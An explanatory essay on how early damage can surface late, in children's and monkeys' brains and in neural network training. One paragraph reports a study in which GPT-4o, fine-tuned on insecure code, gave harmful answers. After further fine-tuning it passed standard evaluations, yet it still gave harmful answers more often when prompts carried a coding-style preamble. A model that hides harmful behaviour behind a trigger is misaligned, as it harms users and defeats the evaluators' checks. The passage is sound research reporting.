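# Early damage and late defects in brains and neural networks

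## What it means for early damage to surface late

Some injuries to the infant brain cause little visible harm until years later. The child recovers, walks and talks at about the usual ages, and falls behind only when classmates begin to plan, control their impulses and organise their own work. Clinicians call this growing into the deficit. *Longitudinal Neuroimaging in Pediatric Traumatic Brain Injury*, a review of brain scanning after childhood head injury, gives the example of the higher executive functions (planning and self-control). These develop in adolescence, so damage to them may not show before then. In the 1940s the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a related idea, that building a mental function takes more intact brain than keeping it. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, also go through a long formative stage, in which the data may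 be bad, a chip may return wrong results, or a run may break off and restart. Can such damage also stay hidden until a later stage?

A boy in Belgium fell six metres at the age of nineteen months and injured both frontal lobes. *Early Bifrontal Brain Injury* (Bonnier, Costet and colleagues, 2010) reports six rounds of tests he took between the ages of three and nine. His language suffered at once, but his self-control seemed sound at first. At 3 years 9 months and again a year later, he scored in the normal range on a test in which a child stands still for 75 seconds. At eight and nine, he had difficulty with tasks that required him to suppress a response.

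The network example comes from OLMo-1B, a small language model whose makers published copies from several points in training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared a copy trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with one trained on 3 trillion. The copy with more training scored better at first, but after both were trained further on examples of how to follow instructions, it scored over 2% worse on several standard tests. The model had only received more of the same training, not damage, so the case shows that a disadvantage in a network can surface late but is not yet evidence about injury.

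### Four claims

People who discuss such cases tend to run four claims together, and each of them can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that early damage has more severe effects than the same damage later. Testing it requires comparing the same injury at two ages on the same measure of outcome. Hebb's establishment claim is an example. In the chapter *The Growth and Decline of Intelligence*, he wrote that some behaviour needs a large amount of brain tissue for its first establishment but "can then persist when the amount of available tissue has been decreased". He inferred this from the test scores of people with birth injuries and of adults after brain surgery. He made an exception for sensory and motor capacities, which tend to end up better after damage in infancy than after later damage. The idea was contentious from the start. Brown (2016) recounts in *Hebb and Cattell*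 that Karl Lashley, Hebb's doctoral supervisor, had found fewer effects from early injury than from late.

The establishment claim does not imply any particular time at which the harm appears. A child who lacks the tissue needed to build a vocabulary could be severely and obviously behind from the first words onwards. Predicting late-appearing harm from Hebb's claim requires a further premise, that children normally build the function in question long after the injury. Showing a delay therefore requires separate evidence, which investigators can get only by testing the same individuals more than once. A comparison of adults injured early with adults injured late cannot show a delay, however large the difference between the two groups.

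The claim about timing is that development or training has a critical period, in which damage or missing input does lasting harm that the same event would not do later. Showing that earlier damage is more severe is not enough to support this claim, because harm might shrink gradually with age at injury and never reach a point where the danger ends. It also matters whether the harm lasts once its cause is gone. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* (Badde, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) holds that evidence for a sensitive period must show that a return to normal experience does not restore normal function. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the corresponding claim for networks, including those trained on blurred images first and sharp ones afterwards.

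Early damage can surface late because of delay, where performance is normal at first and falls behind later, or because of detection, where the tests in use miss the harm. A claim about detection is as much about the tests as about the damaged system. Badde and colleagues found a clear example of missed harm in people born with cataracts who gained sight through surgery. Sighted people get worse at judging which hand was touched first when they cross their hands. The patients did not get worse when the session contained only touches, but they did when the experimenters mixed in sounds. If the experimenters had run only the mixed session, they would have concluded that early blindness had no lasting effect.

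### A formula for delay

Let u(t) be the score of an undamaged system at time t and d(t) the score of the damaged one. The gap between them is

g(t) = u(t) − d(t).

The harm is delayed if g is near zero at a first test and clearly above zero at a later one, with no new damage in between. The table below gives invented scores out of 100 for one undamaged system and three damaged ones, with the gap in brackets.

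| System | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Delayed harm | 39 (g = 1) | 52 (g = 8) | 60 (g = 20) |
| Plain permanent harm | 20 (g = 20) | 40 (g = 20) | 60 (g = 20) |
| Early deficit that closes | 25 (g = 15) | 52 (g = 8) | 79 (g = 1) |

At the third test, the system with delayed harm and the system with plain permanent harm both score 60, so a researcher who first tests them then cannot tell them apart. The system with delayed harm never loses anything it had. Its score rises from 39 to 60, but it falls behind the undamaged system, which improves faster.

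Studies of children show all these patterns. Macmillan's textbook figure *Emergent effects of early brain damage* shows a delayed defect. It plots data from Banich and colleagues (1990) on children with congenital brain damage, who matched other children at age six on two parts of an intelligence test, failed to improve, and were far behind by adolescence. In the nationwide cohort in *Long-Term Growth and Neurodevelopmental Outcomes in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, the gap widened but was present from the first test, so it is not delayed under the formula. The adjusted odds of developmental delay, relative to other children, almost doubled between the ages of about three and five, but 33.2% of the children with cerebral palsy already needed further evaluation at the earlier age, against 38.9% at the later one. In *Visuospatial Attention and Saccadic Inhibitory Control in Children With Cerebral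 Palsy*, children with early brain injuries at first controlled their eye movements worse than their peers, then caught up by 15 or 16.

Each condition in the formula can fail in practice. "Near zero" has to mean smaller than a margin fixed in advance, because a small group or a noisy test can hide a gap of ten points. An undamaged system must also be able to do well on the first test. If no infant can yet do a task, every infant scores zero and g is zero whatever the state of the brain. This is normally the case with what vision researchers call sleeper effects. *Sleeper effects* (2007) defines them as permanent deficits that follow a lack of early experience and affect capabilities that normally emerge long after birth. Its cases are children born with cataracts.

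The condition about new damage is the hardest to meet in people. Two years after his fall, the Belgian boy developed epilepsy, and a scan around then showed more wasting of the frontal cortex than before. The fall alone may have caused his trouble with self-control at eight, or the seizures and wasting may have added to it. A gap can also grow because a child who copes badly with their surroundings learns less from them each year. *Longitudinal Neuroimaging in Pediatric Traumatic Brain Injury* lists this process separately from growing into a deficit.

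### Untested and delayed defects

Each value of g is specific to one test. Suppose the first test shows no gap, but a different, harder test shows one five years later. The defect is latent, meaning that earlier damage caused it but the first tests did not show it. It may have been present at the first test, which did not probe it (an untested defect), or may have arisen only when later development or training came to depend on the damaged part (a delayed defect).

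A problem that has been present since early damage can easily be mistaken for a new one. *The Earliest Behavioral Expression of Focal Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Aksan and colleagues, 2007) describes a fourteen-month-old boy. Surgeons had removed a malformation from his right frontal lobe on his third day of life. He reached his milestones on time, his neurological examination was normal, and his mother's ratings of his communication, social and motor skills were normal too. But he did markedly worse than fifty boys of the same age in laboratory situations designed to provoke emotion and tax attention. He is a single case, but if only the milestones and ratings had been available, any difficulty at school would have looked new.

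It is unclear whether the Belgian boy's weakness in self-control developed late or was present earlier and missed. The statue test may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. Few tests of self-control exist for three-year-olds, and Bonnier and colleagues added more at each visit as he grew. Settling the question would require a more sensitive test at the earlier age, which can't be given once a child has grown older.

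A lesion is the loss of part of a system, such as brain tissue or a network's units and weights. Deprivation is missing or degraded input to an intact system, as when a cataract clouds an otherwise healthy eye or a whole network is given blurred pictures. Hebb's argument is about lesions, and much of the evidence on critical periods is about deprivation, so support for one does not automatically apply to the other. When a chip returns a wrong number in the middle of training, the damage fits neither description well. The data are good and no part of the network is gone, but the network has learned something false from them.

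### How a network is trained

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. A small language model has some tens of millions of them, a large one many billions. Training starts from random weights. At each step a program feeds the network some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are; for a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The program then computes the gradient, which has one entry for each weight and gives the change in the loss if that weight rose slightly. Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

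new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually raise it at the very beginning of training and then lower it towards zero. This schedule complicates any claim about critical periods, because a network that sees bad data first learns from them in large steps and then has only small steps in which to undo the harm with clean data. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again after a stretch of bad data almost closed the gap to a network that had clean data from the start.

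Most language models train with a refinement of this rule. The best-known refinement, Adam, uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to set the size of each update. These averages, called the optimiser state, carry a fault forward into later updates. If an average keeps nine tenths of its old value at every step, a single wrong gradient still has about 35% of its original influence ten steps later.

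The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimiser state. Engineers use checkpoints to restart a run after a crash. Researchers studying latent defects can also use them to give a newly invented test to the network as it was at any saved point, which psychologists cannot do with children.

Language models are trained in two main stages. Pretraining comes first, takes by far the longest, and uses a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a product through fine-tuning on chosen examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

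Measuring a fault's effect requires u(t), the score the network would have had without the fault. This score comes from a matched clean run, which has the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and the same schedule, but no fault. Training loss is a poor substitute. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a faulty machine that kept disturbing the gradients while its training loss stayed identical to that of a healthy machine. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the arithmetic of language models, and some left the weights permanently off course. But different weights do not prove harm, because two networks with different weights can perform equally well, so g compares scores.

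Springer and colleagues had no pair of OLMo-1B checkpoints that differed only in the amount of training text. Their two checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they also differed in learning rate. They therefore trained much smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Long pretraining was a disadvantage in these models too when the fine-tuning learning rate was high enough.

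### What "later" means for a network

A child's later is a matter of age. For a network the word has at least three meanings.

Early damage can surface only after more steps of the same training. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of hardware faults, records the largest change in the loss after a fault and the change that remains at the end of training. Comparing the two separates faults whose effects fade from faults that do lasting damage. Identifying delayed harm also requires knowing when the largest change occurred, because the two figures would be close whether the loss rose at once and stayed up or rose only towards the end.

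Early damage can surface in a further stage of training, as with OLMo-1B. The model that scores better at the end of pretraining may do worse after that stage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. One model finished pretraining with a loss of 2.6088 on held-out text. A version with ten times the decay finished with a worse loss, 2.7064, but did noticeably better at reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal between learning-rate schedules. Such reversals are exceptions, since a lower pretraining loss usually goes with better results afterwards.

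A gap that opens after post-training may be an untested defect rather than a delayed one. Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of their small models and found that the same amount of noise did more harm the longer the models had been pretrained. Anyone could run this test before post-training, but ordinary benchmarks do not measure this fragility, so it is an untested defect by the definition above. A defect is delayed only if even a thorough examination of the pretrained checkpoint would not find it.

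Finally, "later" can mean a new kind of input, with no training in between. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which leads models to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Further fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies seemed to fix this, and the model passed the standard evaluations. When the questions came with an introductory instruction about coding, similar to the one in the insecure-code data, harmful answers were ten times as frequent, though still only 0.41% of the total. Both measurements were of the same checkpoint, so the defect cannot have developed between them.

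## People injured early compared with people injured late

Hebb reached his claim by trying to explain why people could score well on IQ tests after brain surgery, while people with brain injuries from birth did badly on the same kind of test. In the late 1930s he tested patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute after operations on the frontal or temporal lobes for epilepsy, and their IQs seemed no lower. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) combined these cases with others from the medical literature. One patient had an IQ of 160 or more after losing a prefrontal lobe (the front part of the frontal lobe), took an arts degree with honours and did well at medical school. Another had an IQ of 115 after surgeons removed half the cortex. The average over all cases with a reported IQ up to the end of 1941 was 108, at least eight points above that of ordinary adults.

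### Which abilities survived

The Stanford-Binet, the usual IQ test of the time, relied on vocabulary, general information, repeating strings of digits, explaining proverbs and solving familiar problems by common sense. Adults with brain damage outside the speech areas did well on these tasks but much worse on unfamiliar puzzles. Brown describes one of Hebb's patients, R.M., who had lost his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30 he scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests, better than about 93% of people. On mazes and block patterns he scored below the mean, and he failed one non-verbal test completely. Hebb remarked that without the other tests, people might easily have taken R.M.'s Binet score and conversation as proof that his intelligence was unimpaired.

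The good scores were still evidence of intelligence. Vocabulary is among the best measures of intelligence in healthy people, and many of the operated patients managed their work and daily affairs as well as their scores predicted. Hebb concluded that part of adult intelligence comes from experience, and that a person can keep this part after losing a good deal of brain tissue.

If so, an injury before the experience should do more harm. With help from the psychologist Heinz Werner, Hebb examined results for people injured at birth and found that their vocabulary and general information had suffered at least as much as their other abilities. Having less chance to learn words did not seem to explain this, because the people in twelve cases described by Doll, Phelps and Melcher were almost equally far behind in vocabulary and in repeating digits, which hardly depends on schooling. Adults injured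 outside the speech areas tended to keep their vocabulary but lose the ability to solve new problems, while people injured at birth were poor at both.

### Why building could take more than keeping

Hebb's explanation rests on the cell assembly, his term for a group of neurons that have come to excite one another and so act as a unit. He proposed that repeated activity enlarges the contacts between the cells, so each incoming fibre has a stronger effect on the next cell and fewer fibres are needed to make it fire. An assembly therefore needs more fibres to form than to run later.

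Some invented numbers show how this makes age matter. Suppose that a cell has twelve incoming fibres, that it takes ten to fire the cell while the assembly is forming, and that six are enough once the contacts have grown. A lesion destroys four fibres and leaves eight. In an adult the assembly still works, though its margin has shrunk from six spare fibres to two, and Hebb expected such assemblies to be less reliable. In an infant, eight fibres are too few and the assembly never forms. More generally, if forming the assembly takes f fibres and running it takes r, a lesion that leaves m fibres does more harm early than late only when

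r ≤ m < f.

The argument predicts an age difference only for medium-sized lesions, because smaller ones spare the function at both ages and larger ones abolish it at both. It also assumes that no other tissue can supply the missing fibres, an assumption that matters a great deal for language.

The second part of Hebb's mechanism involves chains of assemblies, which he called phase sequences and regarded as the physical basis of a train of thought. With practice, a chain can skip links that were once essential. For example, a person may at first need a visual image to connect two ideas, but later go directly from one to the other. Damage to a visual area of the cortex could therefore prevent an infant from ever making the connection, but leave it intact in an adult who had already made it. Hebb thought this was also why people who go blind late keep some concepts that people born blind cannot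 form.

Hebb summed this up by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". Intelligence A is the inborn capacity to develop, which depends on having a good brain. Intelligence B is the level at which a brain functions after that development. A late injury reduces A but can leave much of B intact, whereas an early injury reduces A before it has produced B. The psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence is a later version of this one. Brown uses their letters to show that Cattell developed his version after hearing Hebb present his theory in 1941, although Cattell later maintained that he had reached it independently.

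The growth of the contacts was a postulate when Hebb wrote. His mechanism explains how the establishment claim could be true, but the evidence for it was still the test scores.

### Weak points in Hebb's comparison

Hebb pointed out one flaw himself. Surgeons avoided the speech areas whenever they could, so most of his adults still had theirs. The people known to have birth injuries might be mainly those whose speech areas were damaged, since doctors could have overlooked the rest. If so, his comparison reflected where people were injured rather than how old they were at the time. He replied that people with palsy, whom doctors had presumably identified by their movements, also had low verbal scores. This weakens the objection, though an injury large enough to cause palsy may reach the speech areas too.

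A second difficulty comes from one of Hebb's own best-known cases. A boy of sixteen fractured his skull and damaged both frontal lobes. Over the next ten years he developed severe epilepsy and was, much of the time, irresponsible and rather dangerous. He scored below 70 on an unfinished IQ test and 84 on a complete one the next day. The surgeon Wilder Penfield then removed both prefrontal lobes, including the scarred tissue. The man's IQ settled near 96 and his psychotic behaviour disappeared. He later served overseas in the army for ten months, until he had another seizure. Hebb concluded that scarred tissue that fires abnormally can disturb the rest of the brain and do more harm than removing it would.

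But in that case surgery had helped some of Hebb's adults by removing the disturbed tissue, whereas most people injured at birth still have theirs. This difference, rather than age, could explain some of the gap between the groups. Hebb also reported that adults whose damage came from accidents or disease often kept their Binet-type scores, so abnormal tissue is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

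He also writes in his chapter that two groups of patients being compared should match in age, education and background, and in the size and type of lesion. His own two groups, adults who had surgery and people injured at birth, do not match in these ways. He also usually could not say how much an adult had lost. Brown notes that only one of the four patients in his first study had taken an IQ test before surgery.

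### The Kennard principle

In the late 1930s Margaret Kennard began damaging the motor cortex of infant monkeys, and she reported that they eventually moved better than adult monkeys with the same lesions. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber later called this the Kennard principle. *Patricia Goldman-Rakic*, an account of that neuroscientist's work on the frontal lobes, explains that he meant that if you are going to have a brain injury, it is better to have it early. The idea appealed to clinicians because children seldom have lasting aphasia (loss of language), even after severe damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere.

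According to *Early neural disruption and auditory processing outcomes in rodent models* (Fitch, Alexander and Threlkeld, 2013), Kennard herself never directly espoused the principle, which spread after her death through simplified accounts of her research. She had found that early lesions did more harm in regions that already worked almost as they do in adults, and that some animals injured early developed deficits later. Her evidence suggested that the outcome depended on the state of the damaged region as well as the animal's age.

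Hebb and Kennard disagreed less than the principles named after them suggest. Kennard's main evidence came from the motor cortex, and Hebb had exempted sensory and motor abilities from his claim. *Plasticity during Early Brain Development Is Determined by Ontogenetic Potential* (2017) argues that the two principles are compatible and that much depends on whether one side of the brain is damaged or both. After damage to one side, a young brain can use the matching area on the other side if that area takes some part in the function early in life. During early development, for example, each hemisphere has nerve tracts to its own side of the body, and the right hemisphere takes part in language. In the fibre example, the healthy hemisphere can raise m above f. Damage to both sides leaves no healthy counterpart, and a young brain is then probably more vulnerable than an older one.

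### Children grouped by age at injury

Modern studies mostly compare children with other children. Anderson, Spencer-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Childhood brain insult*, sorted 163 children with focal (localised) brain injuries into six groups.

| Time of injury | Children |
|---|---|
| First or second trimester of pregnancy | 38 |
| Third trimester to one month after birth | 33 |
| 2 months to 2 years | 23 |
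| 3 to 6 years | 19 |
| 7 to 9 years | 31 |
| After 10 years | 19 |

The groups were similar in their injuries and family backgrounds. Children injured before the age of two had marked deficits across all the cognitive measures, while those injured later scored closer to normal. This counts against a general rule that earlier injury leads to better outcomes. Anderson and colleagues interpreted the result as a linear relation between age at injury and outcome, but a difference between children injured before and after two would also fit an abrupt change, which, unlike a linear relation, would suggest a critical period.

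Behaviour followed a different pattern. Children injured between seven and nine did worse than those injured between three and six, and resembled those injured much earlier. If this holds up in larger groups, no single age of injury is the most dangerous for every function. The review *Longitudinal Neuroimaging in Pediatric Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a similar change in research on head injuries. Earlier studies reported the worst outlook for children injured before eight, while more recent ones have found a complicated, non-linear relation between age at injury and outcome.

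A smaller 2024 comparison, *Intelligence and executive function are associated with age at insult*, covers childhood brain injuries from a range of causes. Mean IQ was 88 in the group injured early and 96 in the group injured late. After adjustment for sex, type of injury, the mother's education and the family's situation, the gap was 7.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 14.4. Just over half of the early group scored at least 15 points below the test's norm of 100, against 17% of the late group. The late group was also better at shifting between tasks and controlling attention. The differences in inhibition and in updating working memory (replacing old items with new ones) were compatible with no effect of age at injury.

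These results agree with Hebb that people injured early do worse, but they fit his explanation less well. If a late injury spares words that a person has already learned, the gap between the early and late groups should be widest on verbal tests. In the 2024 comparison, it was widest on non-verbal tests. This is a weak test of an argument about adults, because the late group were still children when they were injured and had much of their vocabulary yet to learn. It does suggest that early injury can lower IQ without particularly affecting the verbal abilities that his explanation depends on.

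Studies of stroke are less consistent. *From brain injury to classroom*, a 2025 review, cites some that found the poorest cognitive outcomes after strokes in the first year of life and others that found worse outcomes after later strokes. In one study it describes, mean IQ was 91.63 after strokes around birth and 95.42 after strokes between one month and five years, a difference of less than four points. An earlier review found that children with strokes around birth scored more than 24 IQ points below their peers. Estimates for children with strokes around birth therefore vary far more than the two age groups differ, so the choice of patients could easily create or hide an effect of age.

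### Language after a stroke at birth

The best case for the Kennard principle is language. *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth. Each stroke had destroyed at least a third of the territory of the artery that supplies the usual language areas. The comparison group was 12 of their healthy brothers and sisters.

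The participants lay in a scanner and judged whether sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" were correct. In a control condition, they heard the same sentences played backwards and listened for a beep. Comparing brain activity in the two conditions shows which areas process meaningful speech. The siblings all relied mainly on the left hemisphere. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants relied mainly on the right, in areas that mirror the usual left-hemisphere ones. The exception had one of the two smallest strokes.

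Their language was close to normal. They scored significantly lower than their siblings on only one of four tests, an easy test of sentence comprehension, where they averaged 98% and their siblings 99.7%. A modest deficit could go undetected in groups of this size, but the two groups scored almost identically on the hardest sentences of one test, which had one clause inside another.

Adults who have large strokes in the same areas usually do not recover like this, even when the right hemisphere takes over a little of the work. Newport and colleagues suggest that both hemispheres process sentences in the first few years of life, and that this processing only later concentrates in the left. On this view, the right hemisphere can develop an ability it already partly has after an early stroke, but by the time of a late stroke it has specialised in other things, such as recognising emotion in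 a voice. The explanation implies an age limit, but the study could not determine it because all the participants had their strokes at about the same age. The researchers also relied on earlier work for the comparison with adult patients, rather than testing any themselves.

This result conflicts with Hebb's evidence less than it first appears to. His high-scoring adults still had their speech areas, so their scores don't show how losing those areas affects an adult. Losing them may well harm language less at birth than at fifty, while damage elsewhere in the cortex harms verbal ability more in an infant than in an adult. Hebb also relied on tests of vocabulary and general information, whereas Newport's group chose grammar tests that required little memory or problem-solving. The stroke participants did have mild weaknesses in those abilities, with slower processing and slightly smaller short-term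 memories.

Less selected groups of patients do worse. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) reports that most people who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities in movement, thinking or other behaviour. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* (2024) compared 23 people who had strokes around birth with nine who had strokes between two months and sixteen years of age, and with 33 healthy people. The average scores, in standard deviations, were 0.42 for the healthy group, −0.30 for the childhood-stroke group and −0.38 for the group with strokes around birth. The two stroke groups scored almost the same, but nine patients are too few to rule out an effect of age. The study also adjusted the scores for general intelligence, which would remove part of the harm from the comparison if early strokes lower general intelligence too.

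### What comparing ages can separate

Researchers cannot assign the age at which children are injured, so children injured at different ages also differ in other ways. The causes of head injury change as children grow, and similar falls can do different damage. *Longitudinal Neuroimaging in Pediatric Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that a small child has a heavier head relative to its body and a softer brain. The review identifies the extent of damaged tissue as the strongest predictor of outcome, so even a small difference in lesion size between age groups could be mistaken for an effect of age. Matching lesion size is not enough when comparing injuries before birth with later ones. Neurons are still migrating into the cortex between about the thirteenth and twenty-first weeks of pregnancy, and damage at that stage disrupts the brain's construction in a way that a stroke at age eight cannot.

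About a third of people who have a stroke around birth from a blocked blood vessel develop epilepsy, and these children have lower general ability, according to *General ability and specific cognitive functions are lower in children with epilepsy*. Newport's group excluded anyone whose seizures drugs could not control. This shows more clearly what losing tissue does on its own, but it leaves out some of the people the stroke harmed most. Hebb's birth-injured cases were not screened this way, and he had himself shown how much damage abnormal tissue can do.

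Even a perfect match of injuries would leave a problem of arithmetic:

age at testing = age at injury + time since injury.

*Predicting neurocognitive and behavioural outcome after early brain insult* (Anderson, Spencer-Smith and colleagues, 2014) studied 138 children who were aged 10 to 16 when tested and had been injured at some point between early pregnancy and adolescence. At thirteen, a child injured before birth has lived with the damage for more than thirteen years, and a child injured at ten has lived with it for three. If the same injury starts the same slow decline relative to other children at either age, the child injured earlier will score lower at thirteen because the decline has lasted longer. Testing both children three years after injury removes this difference but creates another, since one is then a toddler and the other a teenager, and no single test suits both.

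Comparisons by age at injury can therefore support the claim that early damage is more severe, and with enough age groups they can suggest a critical period. But they cannot reveal a delayed defect, which may make early injury seem more severe than it is. An investigator can avoid both this problem and the mismatched injuries by choosing the site and timing of lesions in animals and then retesting the same animals.

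## Animals given early brain lesions and retested as they grew

Some of Margaret Kennard's infant monkeys, the animals behind the Kennard principle, did not keep their good recovery as they grew older. Fitch and colleagues describe such animals as failing to keep to the normal course of development, which could mean that they stopped improving rather than lost a skill.

In a similar case from the 1960s, Tucker and Kling removed prefrontal cortex from infant monkeys, which then did well on a memory task at 10 months. One of them took the task again at 18 months and was severely impaired, as *Patricia Goldman-Rakic* recounts. This was only one monkey, but Patricia Goldman later retested whole groups.

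### Goldman's monkeys

The memory task was delayed response. A monkey watches someone put food into one of two wells, a screen hides both for a few seconds, and then the monkey chooses. The correct well changes from trial to trial, so the monkey must remember what it has just seen. In a harder, related task called delayed alternation, the food is always in the well the monkey did not choose last time. Monkeys that lose the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the front of the brain) at about two years old fail both tasks.

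Goldman (1972), in *Developmental Determinants of Cortical Plasticity*, asked which part of the brain compensates when monkeys suffer the same loss in infancy. Her first candidate was the orbital cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe. When the monkeys were about two months old, she removed the dorsolateral cortex from four, the orbital cortex from four and both areas from another four. She began testing them when they were a year old.

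Goldman repeated the delayed alternation test almost as an afterthought, at the end of the programme and shortly before she killed the animals for examination. She wanted to check the effects of growing up and expected little change. The younger monkeys were about 15 months old at the first test and 24 months at the second.

At 15 months, the dorsolateral group did not differ significantly from unoperated monkeys. Two of the four learned the task normally, a third was right on 82 to 87% of trials for most of its training without reaching the pass mark, and the fourth was severely impaired. At 24 months, two again passed and two failed, though one of those that failed had passed before. The group's error scores were now higher than those of every unoperated animal. The retest allowed at most 1,000 trials, compared with 2,000 the first time, so a slow learner could have failed for lack of trials.

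A further test greatly strengthens the case that early lesions can cause delayed impairments. According to *Patricia Goldman-Rakic*, four monkeys with dorsolateral lesions performed as well as controls at 12 months, but two had large impairments at 24 months, and all four were severely impaired at 28 months.

The orbital group instead improved between 15 and 24 months. At 15 months, two failed delayed alternation, one needed 1,840 trials and one learned normally. At 24 months, all four solved it, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of unoperated monkeys. Goldman later found that monkeys with infant orbital lesions did as well as controls at 2.5 months on tasks they would fail by the age of one. The table combines these results, although the tasks were not the same at every age. A dash marks an age without a reported result.

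| Area removed in infancy | 2.5 months | 12 to 15 months | 24 to 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital | Like controls | Impaired | Close to controls |
| Dorsolateral | – | Close to controls | Increasingly impaired |
| Both | – | Impaired | Impaired |

A researcher who tested the first two groups only at 15 months would have concluded that infant monkeys recover from dorsolateral lesions but not orbital ones, while one who tested them only at 24 months would have concluded the opposite.

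### A region that is not yet in use

Goldman's explanation is that the dorsolateral cortex matures late and contributes little to these tasks in the first year. Until then, the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that matures early, is enough to perform them. As the dorsolateral cortex matures, the tasks come to depend on it, and a monkey without it begins to do worse than intact monkeys. The orbital cortex would go through the same change earlier, which would explain why orbital lesions had no visible effect at 2.5 months but did by one year.

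A simple formula captures the idea. Let L be the loss that the lesion causes in an adult, and let w(t) be the extent to which the task depends on the missing region at age t, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as in an adult). If nothing else compensates, the gap between normal and injured animals is

g(t) = w(t) × L.

For a dorsolateral lesion, w is small at 12 months and near 1 well into the third year. The damage is complete from the day of surgery, but g stays small until w grows.

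Infant monkeys may perform well after dorsolateral cortex lesions because the caudate takes over the cortex's work, as an older view holds, or because the cortex is not yet doing that work. Kling and Tucker had found that infant monkeys lost their good performance if the caudate was removed along with the dorsolateral cortex, which fits both accounts. Damage to the caudate alone is a better test, since it might do little harm if the cortex could already do the task at one year. Goldman and Rosvold found that even small caudate lesions in infancy caused serious impairments at that age, on the same tests where dorsolateral lesions caused none. This does not quite prove that the cortex was not yet doing the task. The caudate is one of the main structures that receive output from the dorsolateral cortex, so damage there could also have disrupted the work of a functioning cortex.

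The formula also predicts that a deficit will appear at a certain age, however long ago the injury happened. Franzen and Myers (1973), in *Age Effects on Social Behavior Deficits Following Prefrontal Lesions in Monkeys*, provide some support. They removed the prefrontal cortex from six monkeys aged between two weeks and three years and watched them in their social groups. The two three-year-olds paced restlessly, almost stopped calling and played much less. The two-year-old also paced, and it played and called less. The yearling changed little, and the two infants did not change at all. Franzen and Myers put the onset of pacing and hyperactivity at about 24 months, and noted that Tucker and Kling had seen hyperactivity emerge at the age of two in a monkey operated on in infancy. The symptom thus appeared at the same age in a monkey that had lived with its lesion for two years and in one that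 had only just received it. Franzen and Myers did not follow their own infants long enough to see whether the symptom would emerge in them too.

To explain recovery, Goldman also proposed that an area can take on the work of a damaged neighbour only if it is still immature, or "uncommitted", at the time of the injury. The dorsolateral cortex, once mature, could therefore replace the orbital cortex, but the orbital cortex had developed too far to replace the dorsolateral cortex. Monkeys that had lost both areas were still failing delayed alternation at 24 months, which fits this account.

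The lesioned monkeys performed delayed response normally at 12 months but were severely impaired at 28, which suggests that they got worse. This is odd, because if the caudate can support the task at 12 months, losing a region that was not yet involved should not make a monkey worse at it later. The monkey might only stop improving, as Kennard's seem to have done. Perhaps the caudate comes to rely on signals from the cortex as it matures. Goldman's explanation requires something like this, but her lesion experiments did not test it.

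### Switching the region off for a few minutes

If a monkey loses cortex at two months, its brain has ten months to reorganise before a test at 12 months. A good score could mean that the missing region was never needed, or that another part of the brain took over its function. Cooling can separate these possibilities. *Delayed response deficit by cryogenic depression of frontal cortex* (1970) describes monkeys with cooling probes implanted over the dorsolateral cortex. Cooling it to 25–30°C was enough to reversibly impair delayed response, and the impairment was greater when both sides were cooled.

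Cooling can also be used in a growing animal whose brain is otherwise intact. If the region is not yet in use at 12 months, cooling it should make no difference at that age but should impair older monkeys. If cooling does impair 12-month-olds, but monkeys that lost the region in infancy perform well at that age, the monkeys with early lesions must have compensated. Goldman and Alexander ran such experiments in the late 1970s, and *Patricia Goldman-Rakic* reports that the results were similar to those from lesions. This is important support for Goldman's explanation, because the rest of the brain has little time to rewire when a region is cooled for only minutes.

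### Signs that the region works earlier

Adele Diamond, who worked with Goldman in the 1980s, obtained a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that the dorsolateral cortex is idle for the whole first year. Diamond (1991), in *Guidelines for the Study of Brain-Behavior Relationships During Development*, describes two monkeys that lost this cortex at four months and took a test called A-not-B at five months. The test resembles delayed response, but the food stays in one well until the monkey has chosen correctly, usually twice in a row, and then moves to the other. Both monkeys had trained on the test before surgery and done extremely well. The table shows the average percentage of correct choices.

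| Monkeys | 2-second delay | 5-second delay | 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants with dorsolateral lesions (2) | 78 | 74 | 68 |
| Unoperated infant (1) | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Adults with dorsolateral lesions | 63 | 64 | 60 |
| Unoperated adults (3) | 98 | 97 | 97 |

At a ten-second delay, the lesion lowered the infants' scores by 29 percentage points and the adults' by 37. If the formula holds, w was already about 0.8 at five months, but this figure is very rough because it comes from two lesioned infants and one control.

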